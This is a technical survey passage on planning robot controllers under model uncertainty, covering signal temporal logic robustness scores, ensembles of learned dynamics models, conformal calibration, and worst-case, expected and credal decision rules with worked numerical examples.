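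P2L's bounds are not tight either. In a simpler benchmark by the same authors, the controller had to keep a cost below a limit. With 128 records, the bound on the failure probability averaged 0.294, while the true probability averaged 0.164. An alternative based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise the choice of a controller far from a prior, had an average bound of 0.353 and an average true probability of 0.179.

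P2L and DARSY also require different knowledge. P2L needs no Lipschitz bound, but it has to replay recorded disturbances under untried plans, which requires a model or simulator of the drone and a separate record of the disturbances. DARSY needs only states, inputs and next states, not the disturbances. P2L's guarantee covers only runs that start and unfold like the recorded ones, and only formulas that can be decided from a finite record. If the specification changes, the planner has to run P2L again, but it can solve a certified interval MDP for the new formula without more data.

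## How are ensembles of learned models used to plan for signal temporal logic?

Badings and colleagues' tool used about 75 billion simulated steps to certify a plan for the mountain car. Engineers with only a few hours of recordings, or a robot with many joints, usually plan without a certificate. They fit neural networks to the recordings and search for actions that do well in the networks' predictions. If they fit several networks, the networks can disagree, so the planner needs a way to evaluate a plan using all of them.

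### Signal temporal logic and its score

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the labels of LTL with inequalities about real-valued signals, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.5 m". Its operators usually have time limits. For example, $F_{[0,4]}$ means "at some time in the next four seconds". If all the limits are finite, a finite trajectory is enough to decide whether the formula holds.

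Every trajectory also gets a *robustness score* ρ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, give the usual rules. Each inequality has the form μ(x) ≥ 0, and its score is the value of μ. The other rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,t)&=\min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\}\\
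\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,t)&=\max\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\}\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle for four seconds and come within 0.4 m of a goal during that time. It drives along a straight line past the obstacle:

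| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Distance minus 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | **0.3** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 minus distance | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | **0.2** |

"Always" takes the minimum of the second row of numbers, which is 0.3, and "eventually" takes the maximum of the last row, which is 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the trajectory's score is 0.2.

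The score is a safety margin in metres. Moving the robot by some distance changes its distance to the obstacle or goal by at most that much, so the real trajectory still satisfies the formula if every predicted position is off by less than 0.2 m.

### Predict, score, act, repeat

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe the standard way to control a robot with an ensemble. Their method maximises reward, but a planner can use an STL score instead. The loop then runs as follows:

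1. Run the robot with random actions and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train several networks to predict the next state. Chua and colleagues use five, each with its own data set drawn from the recordings with replacement (a *bootstrap* sample). Each network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution.
3. From the robot's current state, propose many sequences of future actions. Simulate each sequence several times with the networks.
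4. Compute the score of every simulated trajectory and combine the scores into one number per action sequence.
5. Propose new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times.
6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and return to step 3. After each trial, add the new data and retrain the networks.

Step 5 can also use gradients, but the exact score is awkward for this. In the example, only the robot's position at the last second affects the score, so the gradient says nothing about the other positions. Meng and Fan replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

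$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac1k\ln\big(e^{kx_1}+\dots+e^{kx_n}\big)$$

The smooth minimum is the same formula with the signs reversed. The smooth maximum always overestimates the true maximum, by up to ln(n)/k, so a trajectory that narrowly misses the goal can get a positive smoothed score. With five time steps and the k = 500 that Meng and Fan use, the excess is at most about 0.003.

When a formula covers the whole run, the planner also needs a record of what has already happened. Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021), in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a robot that must eventually visit two regions. The right action depends on which region the robot has already visited, and the planner can't determine that from its current position alone. When the planner replans, it therefore has to score the recorded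 past together with the predicted future. It also has to look far enough ahead, because a ten-step prediction may show no progress towards a goal that is fifty steps away.

### Combining the members' scores

Suppose five networks each predict one trajectory for each of two plans. Plan A's trajectories score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.3, and plan B's score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
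|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.12 | A |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Minimum | −0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| Share of members satisfied | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.08 | B |
| Mean after capping scores at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | B |

The mean ranks A above B because A's large margins in four members outweigh its violation in the fifth. The minimum and the share of members in which the formula is satisfied both rank B higher, since B satisfies the formula in every member.

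Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation penalises disagreement between the models. Here B wins if the multiple is above 0.77. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) similarly penalises uncertain predictions, using soft and hard costs, but its tasks are not STL formulas.

The cap comes from Meng and Fan, who set it to 0.5 and apply it to trajectories from different starting states. It stops the optimiser from improving trajectories that already succeed easily at the expense of those that fail. The cap must be low enough to have this effect, since A still wins at 0.5 and B wins only below 0.225. A capped mean also limits the share of failures. A satisfying trajectory contributes at most the cap γ and a violating one at most 0, so a mean of m implies that at least a fraction m/γ of the trajectories satisfy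 the formula.

The planner has to score each trajectory before averaging across the ensemble. Chua and colleagues average the reward at each time step and then sum the averages, which gives the same total as summing each trajectory first. The order does matter for an "always" formula, because its score is the minimum over time steps. Suppose one member predicts clearances of −0.2 and 0.4 m at two successive steps, and another predicts 0.4 and −0.2 m. The average clearance is 0.1 m at both steps, so "always clear of the obstacle" appears to hold with a margin of 0.1 m, although both members predict a collision.

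If each network predicts a distribution, the planner can estimate the satisfaction probability in each member as the fraction of its simulated runs that satisfy the formula, then average these fractions or take the lowest. Chua and colleagues simulate 20 runs per action sequence, only four per member, so each fraction is a multiple of 0.25. The minimum score over all 20 runs should not replace the lowest fraction, because it reflects bad luck within a model as well as doubt about which model is right, and so falls as the planner adds runs.

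### Why a robustness score is not a probability

A score of 0.2 m is the amount of error a trajectory can tolerate, but it doesn't measure how likely a larger error is. If the only risk is a normally distributed error in one distance, a margin of 0.2 m is enough with probability 0.99997 when the standard deviation is 0.05 m, but only 0.66 when it is 0.5 m. The score also depends on units. If a formula limits both a distance and an angle, switching the angle from radians to degrees can change which of them determines the score, and therefore which plan scores highest.

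A plan with a higher mean score can be less likely to satisfy the specification. A plan that scores 10 one time in ten and fails with −1 otherwise has a mean score of 0.1, while a plan that always scores 0.05 has a lower mean but never fails. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore maximise the satisfaction probability and use the expected score only for evaluation. In their simulations, this produced higher satisfaction rates and higher scores than existing methods that use the score as a reward.

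Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in two simulated navigation tasks, where maximising the expected score gave better results on both measures than maximising the satisfaction probability. One likely reason is that the success count stays at zero while every attempt fails, but the score still distinguishes a near miss (−0.1) from a worse failure (−0.8). The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Bozkurt and colleagues' method differs in its objective and also uses an automaton to remember progress on the formula. A planner can in any case search with the score and then count how many simulated runs satisfy the formula before it commits to a plan.

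Test runs can give a lower bound on the probability that a plan satisfies the formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses the lowest score in a set of independent runs, which gives the same kind of bound as the lowest satisfaction probability did in the scenario approach. If the lowest score in 299 runs is positive, the plan satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.99, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the system that produced the runs, so runs simulated with the ensemble don't give a guarantee for the real system.

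### One member per run or a new one at every step?

Chua and colleagues compare two ways to simulate a run with the ensemble. One uses the same network for the whole run, which assumes fixed dynamics. The other picks a network at random at every step, which treats the dynamics as changing by chance, not to defeat the plan.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose five networks predict that the robot drifts sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 cm per step, and the formula requires it to stay within 30 cm of the center line for 25 steps.

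| Simulation | Standard deviation of final drift | Share of runs satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one network | 35 cm | 0.6 |
| Pick a new network at every step | 7 cm | above 0.999 |

If the robot's drift is fixed but unknown, it is correct to use the same network throughout each simulated trajectory, and the plan fails for two of the five candidate drift values. Picking a new network at every step lets errors to the left and right cancel, which amounts to simulating the averaged model. That would be correct here only if the drift changed at random from step to step.

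Keeping the same network throughout each run also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among runs of one network measures randomness in the dynamics, and the spread between the networks' averages measures how much the networks disagree. A robot that has to learn its dynamics should explore where this disagreement is large.

In Chua and colleagues' experiments, however, the simulation method made little difference, and the type of model mattered more. They used four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. Ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best on every task except the pole, and single networks that predict one value did worst. On the half-cheetah, the ensemble matched proximal policy optimisation, a leading method that doesn't use a model, with 125 times fewer samples.

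These tasks reward progress at each step, and the robot replans after every action, so it can correct a drift before it builds up. Errors may be more likely to violate a formula with a long deadline or a narrow margin. Such a formula is also harder to plan for, because a fixed action sequence has to work for every model in the ensemble and cannot react to evidence about which one is right.

### Which STL controllers really use ensembles?

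Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied the loop to STL, but with one network that predicts a single next state. They train it on random actions in a simulator, then search for the action sequence with the highest score. These are four of their five tasks, with results averaged over 30 runs:

| Task | Requirement | Training trajectories | Steps predicted | Score |
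|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | eventually get past position 0.4 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.047 ± 0.001 |
| Robot arm | eventually bring each coordinate within 0.1 of a target | 2,000 | 10 | 0.067 ± 0.006 |
| Cruise control | eventually stay 15 to 50 units behind another car | 400 | 2 | 7.68 ± 5.47 |
| Parking | eventually bring both coordinates within 0.02 of a spot | 400 | 5 | 0.017 ± 0.004 |

The fifth task is to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the center. The score came close to its maximum of 0.1. The average scores are positive for all the tasks, but Kapoor and colleagues report a success rate only for the robot arm, where it was 100%. They say the cruise control score was consistently positive. The reported mean and standard deviation do not confirm this, because normally distributed scores with those values would be negative about 8% of the time.

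The cruise-control result is also weaker evidence than the formula suggests. On a finite trajectory, the score of "eventually always" equals the score of the last state, because "always" can begin there. A run in which the car comes far too close and then drops back can therefore get a good score. None of the five formulas requires reaching several goals in a certain order, the kind of task for which temporal logic would be most useful.

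Kapoor and colleagues used a single prediction because the noise in their tasks did not change over time, so they considered the average next state sufficient. Liu and colleagues object to planning with a single deterministic model in general, because the planner relies fully on its predictions even where they are inaccurate. They use *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network so that repeated predictions from the same state differ, and they treat the spread of these predictions as a sign of uncertainty. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes Liu and colleagues' model as deterministic, which overlooks the dropout. The model is still not an ensemble of separately trained networks, because all the predictions come from one set of weights.

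Liu and colleagues train a controller to maximise the expected score, and a filter then changes its actions where necessary to keep the robot away from unsafe states. The filter leaves a margin proportional to the model's estimated uncertainty. The researchers report that the method satisfied its specifications after very few runs of the system, but acknowledge that the filter improves safety without guaranteeing it. The model can be biased, the filter approximates how errors affect safety, and an error can exceed the margin.

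Most later methods do not use learned ensembles. Meng and Fan train a neural network to choose actions, but they assume the dynamics are known. On their hardest tasks, the share of runs that satisfied the formula was 20% to 40% higher than with the next best method. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) handles unknown dynamics by learning a library of short movements, estimating how far each carries the robot in a given time, and combining them into a path. Other systems use a learned model, guided by the formula, to generate trajectories or short segments that they join together. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes three such systems, LTL-DoG, TeLoGraF and DOPPLER.

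Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, also assume known dynamics. They point out that adding the STL score to a sampling planner's cost has no direct link to a condition that guarantees the formula. They therefore turn the formula into a time-varying region that the robot must never leave. In their example, a robot at position −2 must stay above −4 and reach 0 within five steps. Requiring its position to be at least t − 5 at step t ensures that it reaches 0 by step 5. Enforcing such conditions exactly would guarantee the formula, but their real-time program only approximates them.

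A planner can also obtain several models from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that is narrowed using data. The planner can draw any number of plausible dynamics functions from this distribution. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows that a finite number of draws is enough to construct a set of states that the system could reach. These draws have a clearer meaning than separately trained networks because each comes from a stated posterior. But Chua and colleagues note that Gaussian processes perform poorly with many dimensions and with sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the ground.

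| Work | Dynamics | Several models? | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | learned | yes, five networks | reward |
| Kapoor and colleagues | learned | no | STL score |
| Liu and colleagues | learned | partly, through dropout | expected STL score |
| Meng and Fan | given | no | capped STL score |
| Zhao and colleagues | given | no | cost, with an STL condition |
| Prajapat and colleagues | learned | yes, sampled functions | safe control, not STL |

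None of these methods optimises an STL score over separately trained networks, though others may well do so. The case for this approach rests largely on separate results for ensembles that maximise reward and single models that maximise an STL score. Those results don't show whether the mean score, the minimum score or the share of ensemble members that predict satisfaction works best for STL on a real robot.

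### When all the members are wrong

Ensemble members are far from independent. *Bridging Active Exploration* trains networks that differ only in their initial weights. Bootstrap samples add some variety, but each contains about 63% of the recorded transitions, and none includes a situation that was never recorded. If the robot has only driven on dry floors, all five networks may predict normal braking on a wet one. A planner would then accept a plan that ends in a collision, whether it uses the minimum across members, the share of members that predict satisfaction, or a penalty on disagreement.

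Even if the ensemble members were independent, their agreement would support only a weak claim. If a plan satisfies the formula under all five models drawn independently from some distribution, the 95% lower bound on the share of that distribution under which it does so is 0.55. Raising the bound to 0.95 would take 59 draws. *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning* (Sessa, Frick and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee of this kind, which grows stronger with the number of samples. Its method assumes known dynamics and requires the formula to hold for many recorded disturbances. Those disturbances are independent samples of the real uncertainty, whereas networks trained on one data set are not.

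The optimiser tends to pick plans whose predicted scores are too high, and an ensemble reduces this problem only as far as its members' errors differ. On two of their tasks, Kapoor and colleagues try 3,500 action sequences before every step. Suppose every sequence has a true score of −0.1, and a model's errors are independent between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best sequence will then appear to score about 0.26. Averaging five members with independent errors lowers this to about 0.06, but if the members share the same errors, it stays at 0.26. In practice, similar action sequences have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller.

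### Calibration and conformal prediction

Members of an ensemble can share an error that comparing them with each other won't reveal, so the planner has to compare their predictions with real outcomes. The simplest way is to calibrate the fraction of members that predict a plan will satisfy the formula. For example, if the robot carries out 100 plans that four of the five members predicted would succeed, and 60 do, the planner can estimate the chance of success for such plans as 0.6, give or take 0.1, instead of 0.8. The test plans must come from the same optimiser the robot will use, because the members' predictions are likely to have larger errors on optimised plans than on random ones.

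*Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, use it for a robot that moves among pedestrians or other vehicles. They train a predictor on part of the recorded trajectories and measure its errors on K others. After sorting these errors, they use the one at position

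$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

as the bound. A new error stays within it with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this takes at least 19 trajectories, and with 99 the bound is the 95th smallest error. The predictor can be any network, however poor, but a poor one gives a large bound.

One bound covers all agents and time steps because an STL formula can link different times. Yu and colleagues then look for actions that satisfy the formula for every movement of the other agents within the bound, so the robot satisfies it with probability at least 1 − δ.

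Yu and colleagues assume that the robot's own dynamics are known and that the other agents do not change their behavior in response to it. An ensemble that models the robot itself violates the corresponding assumption, because its errors depend on the actions the planner chooses. Yu and colleagues mention robust and adaptive versions of conformal prediction that could relax this assumption. A simpler remedy is to freeze the networks and the planner, run them from random starting points, and record how far each predicted score exceeds the real one. If the 95th smallest excess in 99 runs is 0.15, then with probability 0.95 the real score on a new run is no more than 0.15 below the predicted score. Retraining the networks requires new calibration runs.

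This catches errors that all the members share, provided those errors occur in the calibration runs. For example, if those runs all took place on dry floors, the bound does not cover wet floors.

The 95% is also an average over calibration sets and new runs. With 99 calibration runs, about one set in twenty produces a bound that holds with probability below 0.91. Suppose also that one plan in ten has a predicted score above 0.15, and the robot carries out only those plans. The 5% of plans whose predicted scores are too high by more than 0.15 could all be among them, so up to half of the plans it carries out could fail. To measure the failure rate, the engineer has to run a separate test on plans that pass the threshold.

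## Should a planner optimise the worst-case, expected or credal satisfaction probability?

In the three-plan example, B had the highest worst-case satisfaction probability, A had the highest expected satisfaction probability, and C had the highest lower expectation over the credal set. Decision theorists have argued over these rules for decades, mostly about single choices. In planning, however, a robot acts many times and learns in between, so the action that is best under a rule before the run can differ from the one that is best under the same rule halfway through.

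### Which models belong in the worst case?

A worst-case guarantee does not require assigning weights to the models. If the true model is on the list, the plan succeeds with at least the stated probability, and anyone can check this bound one model at a time. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) notes that regulators in safety-critical fields such as medicine have to examine a plan before anyone uses it, which is a practical reason to plan in advance against a whole set of models.

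Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), whom Troffaes cites for Γ-maximin, derived this cautious rule from conditions on preferences. The characteristic condition is that someone who is indifferent between two options never likes a mixture of them less. The coin toss between A and C is such a mixture, and it guaranteed more than either plan alone. Together with more standard conditions, this condition implies that the person acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The theorem does not determine which set to use. The worst case over models is the extreme in which the set contains every weighting of the models.

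The main objection to the worst-case rule is that one implausible model can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose a plan has a satisfaction probability of 0.95 in nineteen experts' models and 0.40 in a twentieth expert's model, while a rival plan has 0.50 in all twenty. A worst-case planner picks the rival, losing 0.45 in nineteen models to gain 0.10 in one, even if the twentieth model is wrong because its expert mixed up two robots.

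The best reply is to fix a rule for admitting models before computing any plan, and data can supply that rule. Suppose one model gives "south" a 0.1 chance of reaching s4, another gives it 0.4, and the robot reaches s4 in 20 of 50 trials. If 0.1 were right, 20 or more successes would occur in about two of every hundred million such experiments. The planner can therefore drop that model, which raises the guarantee for repeated service from 0.1 to 0.4.

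This reply is weakest for formulas without a deadline. No number of round trips without a slip rules out every model in which slips are rare, and one such model lowers the worst-case probability of shuttling forever to 0. With a deadline of 50 trips, a slip probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip lowers that probability only to 0.995, so the planner can keep the model.

Any admission rule also treats a model as either fully possible or impossible, which can look arbitrary near the boundary. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, answer that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, since some probabilities are known to be exactly zero. That answer helps with a list of experts' models or a known transition graph, but not with a 95% confidence region, where the planner could as well have chosen 99%.

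Another complaint about the worst case is that it lets every move go wrong at once. Grand-Clément covers uncertainty sets called "lightning does not strike twice", which limit how many transition distributions can deviate from their estimates. In the earlier 20-move example, the certified bound was 0.56. It would be 0.77 if at most three moves could be as bad as their lower limits, but the trials do not establish that limit of three.

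The coin toss can also be hard to defend. Grand-Clément notes that leaving part of a decision to a random number generator is difficult to explain to practitioners. A hospital may well prefer plan B, which guarantees 0.70, to a lottery whose guarantee of 0.747 holds only before the toss.

### When is the average enough?

For a single run, the expected satisfaction probability is the planner's probability of success. It takes into account evidence about which models are likely, not just which are possible. Optimising it also rewards learning, as does optimising the worst case over a fixed list of models when the plan has memory.

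A planner that maximises expected satisfaction probability can choose a plan that is certain to fail in a plausible model. Suppose plan D always succeeds in models with a total weight of 0.9 and always fails in the rest, while plan E succeeds with probability 0.89 in every model. The planner chooses D because its expected probability is 0.90. For a single delivery this seems right, since the customer has no reason to care whether the parcel is lost through bad luck or because a model was wrong.

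The objection to expectation is much stronger when many runs share the same unknown. If a company sends out 1,000 robots with plan D, there is a 10% chance that none of them delivers. With plan E, about 890 deliver. The company can account for this and still use expected satisfaction probability by writing the requirement for the whole fleet. For the formula "at least 800 of the 1,000 robots deliver", the expected satisfaction probability is 0.90 under D and very close to 1 under E. Part of the objection therefore comes from specifying a single run when the planner cares about many.

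The prior is harder to defend. In Troffaes' example of six bets on a coin, one bet is best if the chance of heads is below 0.4, another if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and a third if it is above 2/3. A planner that picks a single probability from the allowed range without support has in effect picked the bet. More data usually settle the choice, but not for requirements such as shuttling forever.

### Credal sets and undecided plans

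A credal set lets the planner state only what it can defend about the weights. The cost is that several plans may survive. Troffaes applies five rules to the six bets:

| Rule | Bets left |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin (highest lower expectation) | 1 |
| Γ-maximax (highest upper expectation) | 1 |
| E-admissibility | 3 |
| Maximality | 4 |
| Interval dominance | 5 |

Interval dominance rejects a bet only if its upper expectation is below another bet's lower expectation. Troffaes considers this criterion arguably too lenient, and considers Γ-maximin appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

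A robot at a junction has to commit to one plan, so the planner needs a rule for choosing among the E-admissible ones. Levi proposed choosing the one with the best worst case. In the three-plan example, with model 3's weight between 0.1 and 0.5, A and C are E-admissible, and the rule picks C because its worst case is 0.68 against A's 0.40. If the planner allows mixtures, the coin toss between A and C is also E-admissible, because both plans are optimal when the weight is 0.27. The rule then picks the coin toss, whose worst case is 0.747. In both cases the planner avoids B, which is not optimal under any weighting.

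When the planner cannot decide, it can also identify what to investigate. Here the choice between A and C depends only on whether model 3's weight is above or below 0.27, so only evidence about that weight could settle it.

### MDPs with imprecise probabilities

An MDP with imprecise probabilities attaches a credal set of next-state distributions to each state and action. If these sets are independent, it is mathematically the same as a rectangular robust MDP, and robust value iteration computes the Γ-maximin plan. Replacing the minimum over each credal set with a maximum gives Γ-maximax. Troffaes cites Satia and Lave's 1973 work on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities for this best-case optimisation.

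Let p be the probability that the robot gets from the hazard cell to s4. On the robot grid, starting east satisfies F goal with probability p, and starting south satisfies it with probability 0.1 + 0.1p. If p lies between 0.05 and 0.5, Γ-maximin selects south because its worst-case probability is 0.105, compared with 0.05 for east. Γ-maximax selects east because its best-case probability is 0.5, compared with 0.15 for south. Both plans are E-admissible because each is best for some p in the interval.

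E-admissibility is harder to compute than either of these rules when the models are linked. Suppose a drone has to choose left or right at each of two junctions. Under a north wind, it passes each junction with probability 0.9 if it goes left and 0.5 if it goes right. Under a south wind, these probabilities are reversed. The wind does not change during the flight.

| Plan | North wind | South wind |
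|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| right, right | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| left, right | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| right, left | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any weights on the two winds, one of the top two plans has an expected value of at least 0.53, so the other two are never E-admissible. A planner that checked each junction separately would keep all four plans, because each action is best under some wind. With ten junctions it would keep 1,024 plans, but only two of them can be best if the wind is the same at every junction.

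### Changing the plan halfway through

Suppose a parcel is behind the left door with probability 2/3 and behind the right door otherwise. A light in the hall is red or green, and the planner knows nothing about how the light's colour relates to the parcel's location. The credal set contains every joint distribution of colour and location in which the parcel is behind the left door with probability 2/3. This is a version of an example by Grünwald and Halpern.

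Before seeing the light, the best cautious plan is to go left whatever its colour, which guarantees a satisfaction probability of 2/3. Suppose the light is red. It might be red only when the parcel is on the right, or only when it is on the left, so the conditional probability that the parcel is on the left can be anything from 0 to 1. Going left then guarantees nothing, so the planner tosses a coin to guarantee 1/2. The same happens if the light is green, so the planner is certain to abandon its plan for one that it ranked lower before seeing the light. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld has argued against Γ-maximin in sequential problems.

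The worst case over a list of models has the same problem. With the harmless test (positive with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2), following the majority of 101 results succeeded with probability about 0.98. Suppose 61 tests are positive, which makes the results about 5,000 times as likely under model 1. Both models are still possible, and each final action fails in one of them. A planner that now restarts the worst-case calculation with both models on the list therefore tosses a coin. So a robot that replans from scratch after every step can lose the guarantee it started with.

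Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency as a switch between two games. If an opponent fixes the distribution before the observation, the original plan is right before and after the observation. If the opponent chooses after the observation, the coin toss is right at both times. For fixed dynamics, the remedy is to start by computing a complete plan with memory and then keep to it.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) found the condition under which a cautious planner can update each distribution and replan without contradicting its earlier plan. The set of priors must be *rectangular* for the order in which information arrives. This means it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's distribution over the next observation with conditional distributions from any members, possibly a different member for each observation. According to Grünwald and Halpern, Epstein and Schneider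 proved that rectangularity ensures dynamic consistency if every distribution gives every observation a positive probability, and that dynamically consistent preferences of this kind correspond to a rectangular set. Robust MDPs use the same idea in their rectangular uncertainty sets.

A planner can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this may make the set much larger. In the hall with the light, the enlarged set contains every distribution over the four combinations of light and location, including one in which the parcel is certainly on the right. The planner can no longer rely on "left" having probability 2/3, so the guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

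Another example from Grünwald and Halpern starts with only two distributions. The light is red or green with equal probability and has no connection to the parcel, which is on the left with probability 2/3 in one distribution and 1/3 in the other. Making this set rectangular adds two more distributions:

| Distribution | "Left" if red | "Left" if green |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| original | 1/3 | 1/3 |
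| added | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| added | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the added distributions, the light predicts where the parcel is, although nobody proposed that link. With ten equally likely observations instead of two, the two original distributions would grow to 1,024. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also shows that specifying how information will arrive can increase the ambiguity a cautious decision maker perceives.

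This enlargement is unavoidable for most credal sets over fixed models. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that a set built from several priors and known likelihoods is rectangular if the true parameter comes before the data, but a planner sees the data first. If every observation is possible under every parameter value, no set can be rectangular in both orders unless it starts from a single prior. A planner with fixed models therefore has to commit to its plan, accept a larger set or settle on one prior. Grünwald and Halpern observe that the inconsistency cannot arise with one prior.

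Weighted sets of distributions partly solve this problem. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) gives each distribution a weight and considers updating the weights by how well each distribution predicted the observations. After the 61 positive tests, model 2's weight would fall to about 1/5,000 of model 1's, so the planner would choose the action for model 1. The paper still relies on a form of rectangularity to ensure that its consistency conditions hold.

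### Combining probabilities over models and runs

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the percentile criterion to a formula ψ of the logic PCTL, in MDPs with randomly distributed parameters. It looks for the plan that maximises λ, where ψ must hold with probability at least λ in a set of models whose total probability is at least 1 − ε.

Suppose a plan has a posterior probability of at least 0.95 of satisfying the formula with probability at least 0.9. In the worst case it reaches exactly 0.9 in models with weight 0.95 and fails completely in the others. The overall probability of success is therefore at least

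$$0.95\cdot 0.9+0.05\cdot 0=0.855$$

If the plan's satisfaction probability is also known to be at least 0.6 in every model, the bound rises to 0.855 + 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.885.

The pair (0.95, 0.9) gives more information than its product, 0.855. It means that, with probability at least 0.95, the true model is one in which the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.9. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.855 in every model has the same overall probability but never reaches 0.9. The difference matters over repeated runs in the same unknown model. Under the pair's guarantee, the probability that ten runs all succeed is at least 0.95 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.33, compared with 0.855¹⁰ ≈ 0.21 for ten independent runs at 0.855.

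A confidence level does not combine with λ in the same way. If a method certifies λ = 0.9 with 95% confidence, the product, 0.855, is valid only as an average over the data sets the method might have received, and only if the method would certify at least 0.9 for all of them.

The percentile criterion also ignores how badly a plan fails in the models it leaves out. At a tolerated risk of 5%, it prefers a plan whose satisfaction probability is 0.90 in models with total weight 0.95 and 0 in the rest to a plan that achieves 0.89 in every model. The first plan's expected satisfaction probability is only 0.855, compared with 0.89 for the second. A planner using this criterion should at least check the expected satisfaction probability as well.

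Delage and Mannor (2010) proved that finding the best plan under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, even for reward objectives. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, they instead maximise a second-order approximation of the expected return. The resulting plan is within order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N^*}$ of the percentile optimum, where $N^*$ reflects the amount of data and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated risk, so the bound is looser when data are scarce or the tolerated risk is small. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the same criterion with rectangular uncertainty sets, which make the problem easier to solve.

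### What experiments say about the criteria

Rigter and colleagues compared minimax regret with several alternatives on three kinds of problem with 12 to 15 models each: choosing medical treatments over several days, crossing a grid with hidden swamps and obstacles, and steering an underwater glider through forecast ocean currents. They measured each plan's maximum regret and divided it by the worst result of any method on the same problem, so lower is better and 1 is worst.

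Their algorithm lets nature switch models every n steps. Setting n = 1 gives the varying-dynamics assumption, and increasing n brings the assumption closer to fixed dynamics. The eight other variants in the table's last column include a worst-case plan, the best plan for an averaged model, an older approximation of regret, and randomised versions.

| Problem | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Best of the eight other variants |
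|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Disaster rescue grid | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.353 |
| Underwater glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.557 |

Linking the models over just three steps (n = 3) lowered regret on all three problems, but increased the average computing time on the medical problems from 5 to 78 seconds. In tests on 100 new models per problem, n = 3 was still best for the grid and the glider, but another variant beat it on the medical problems, 0.574 to 0.625.

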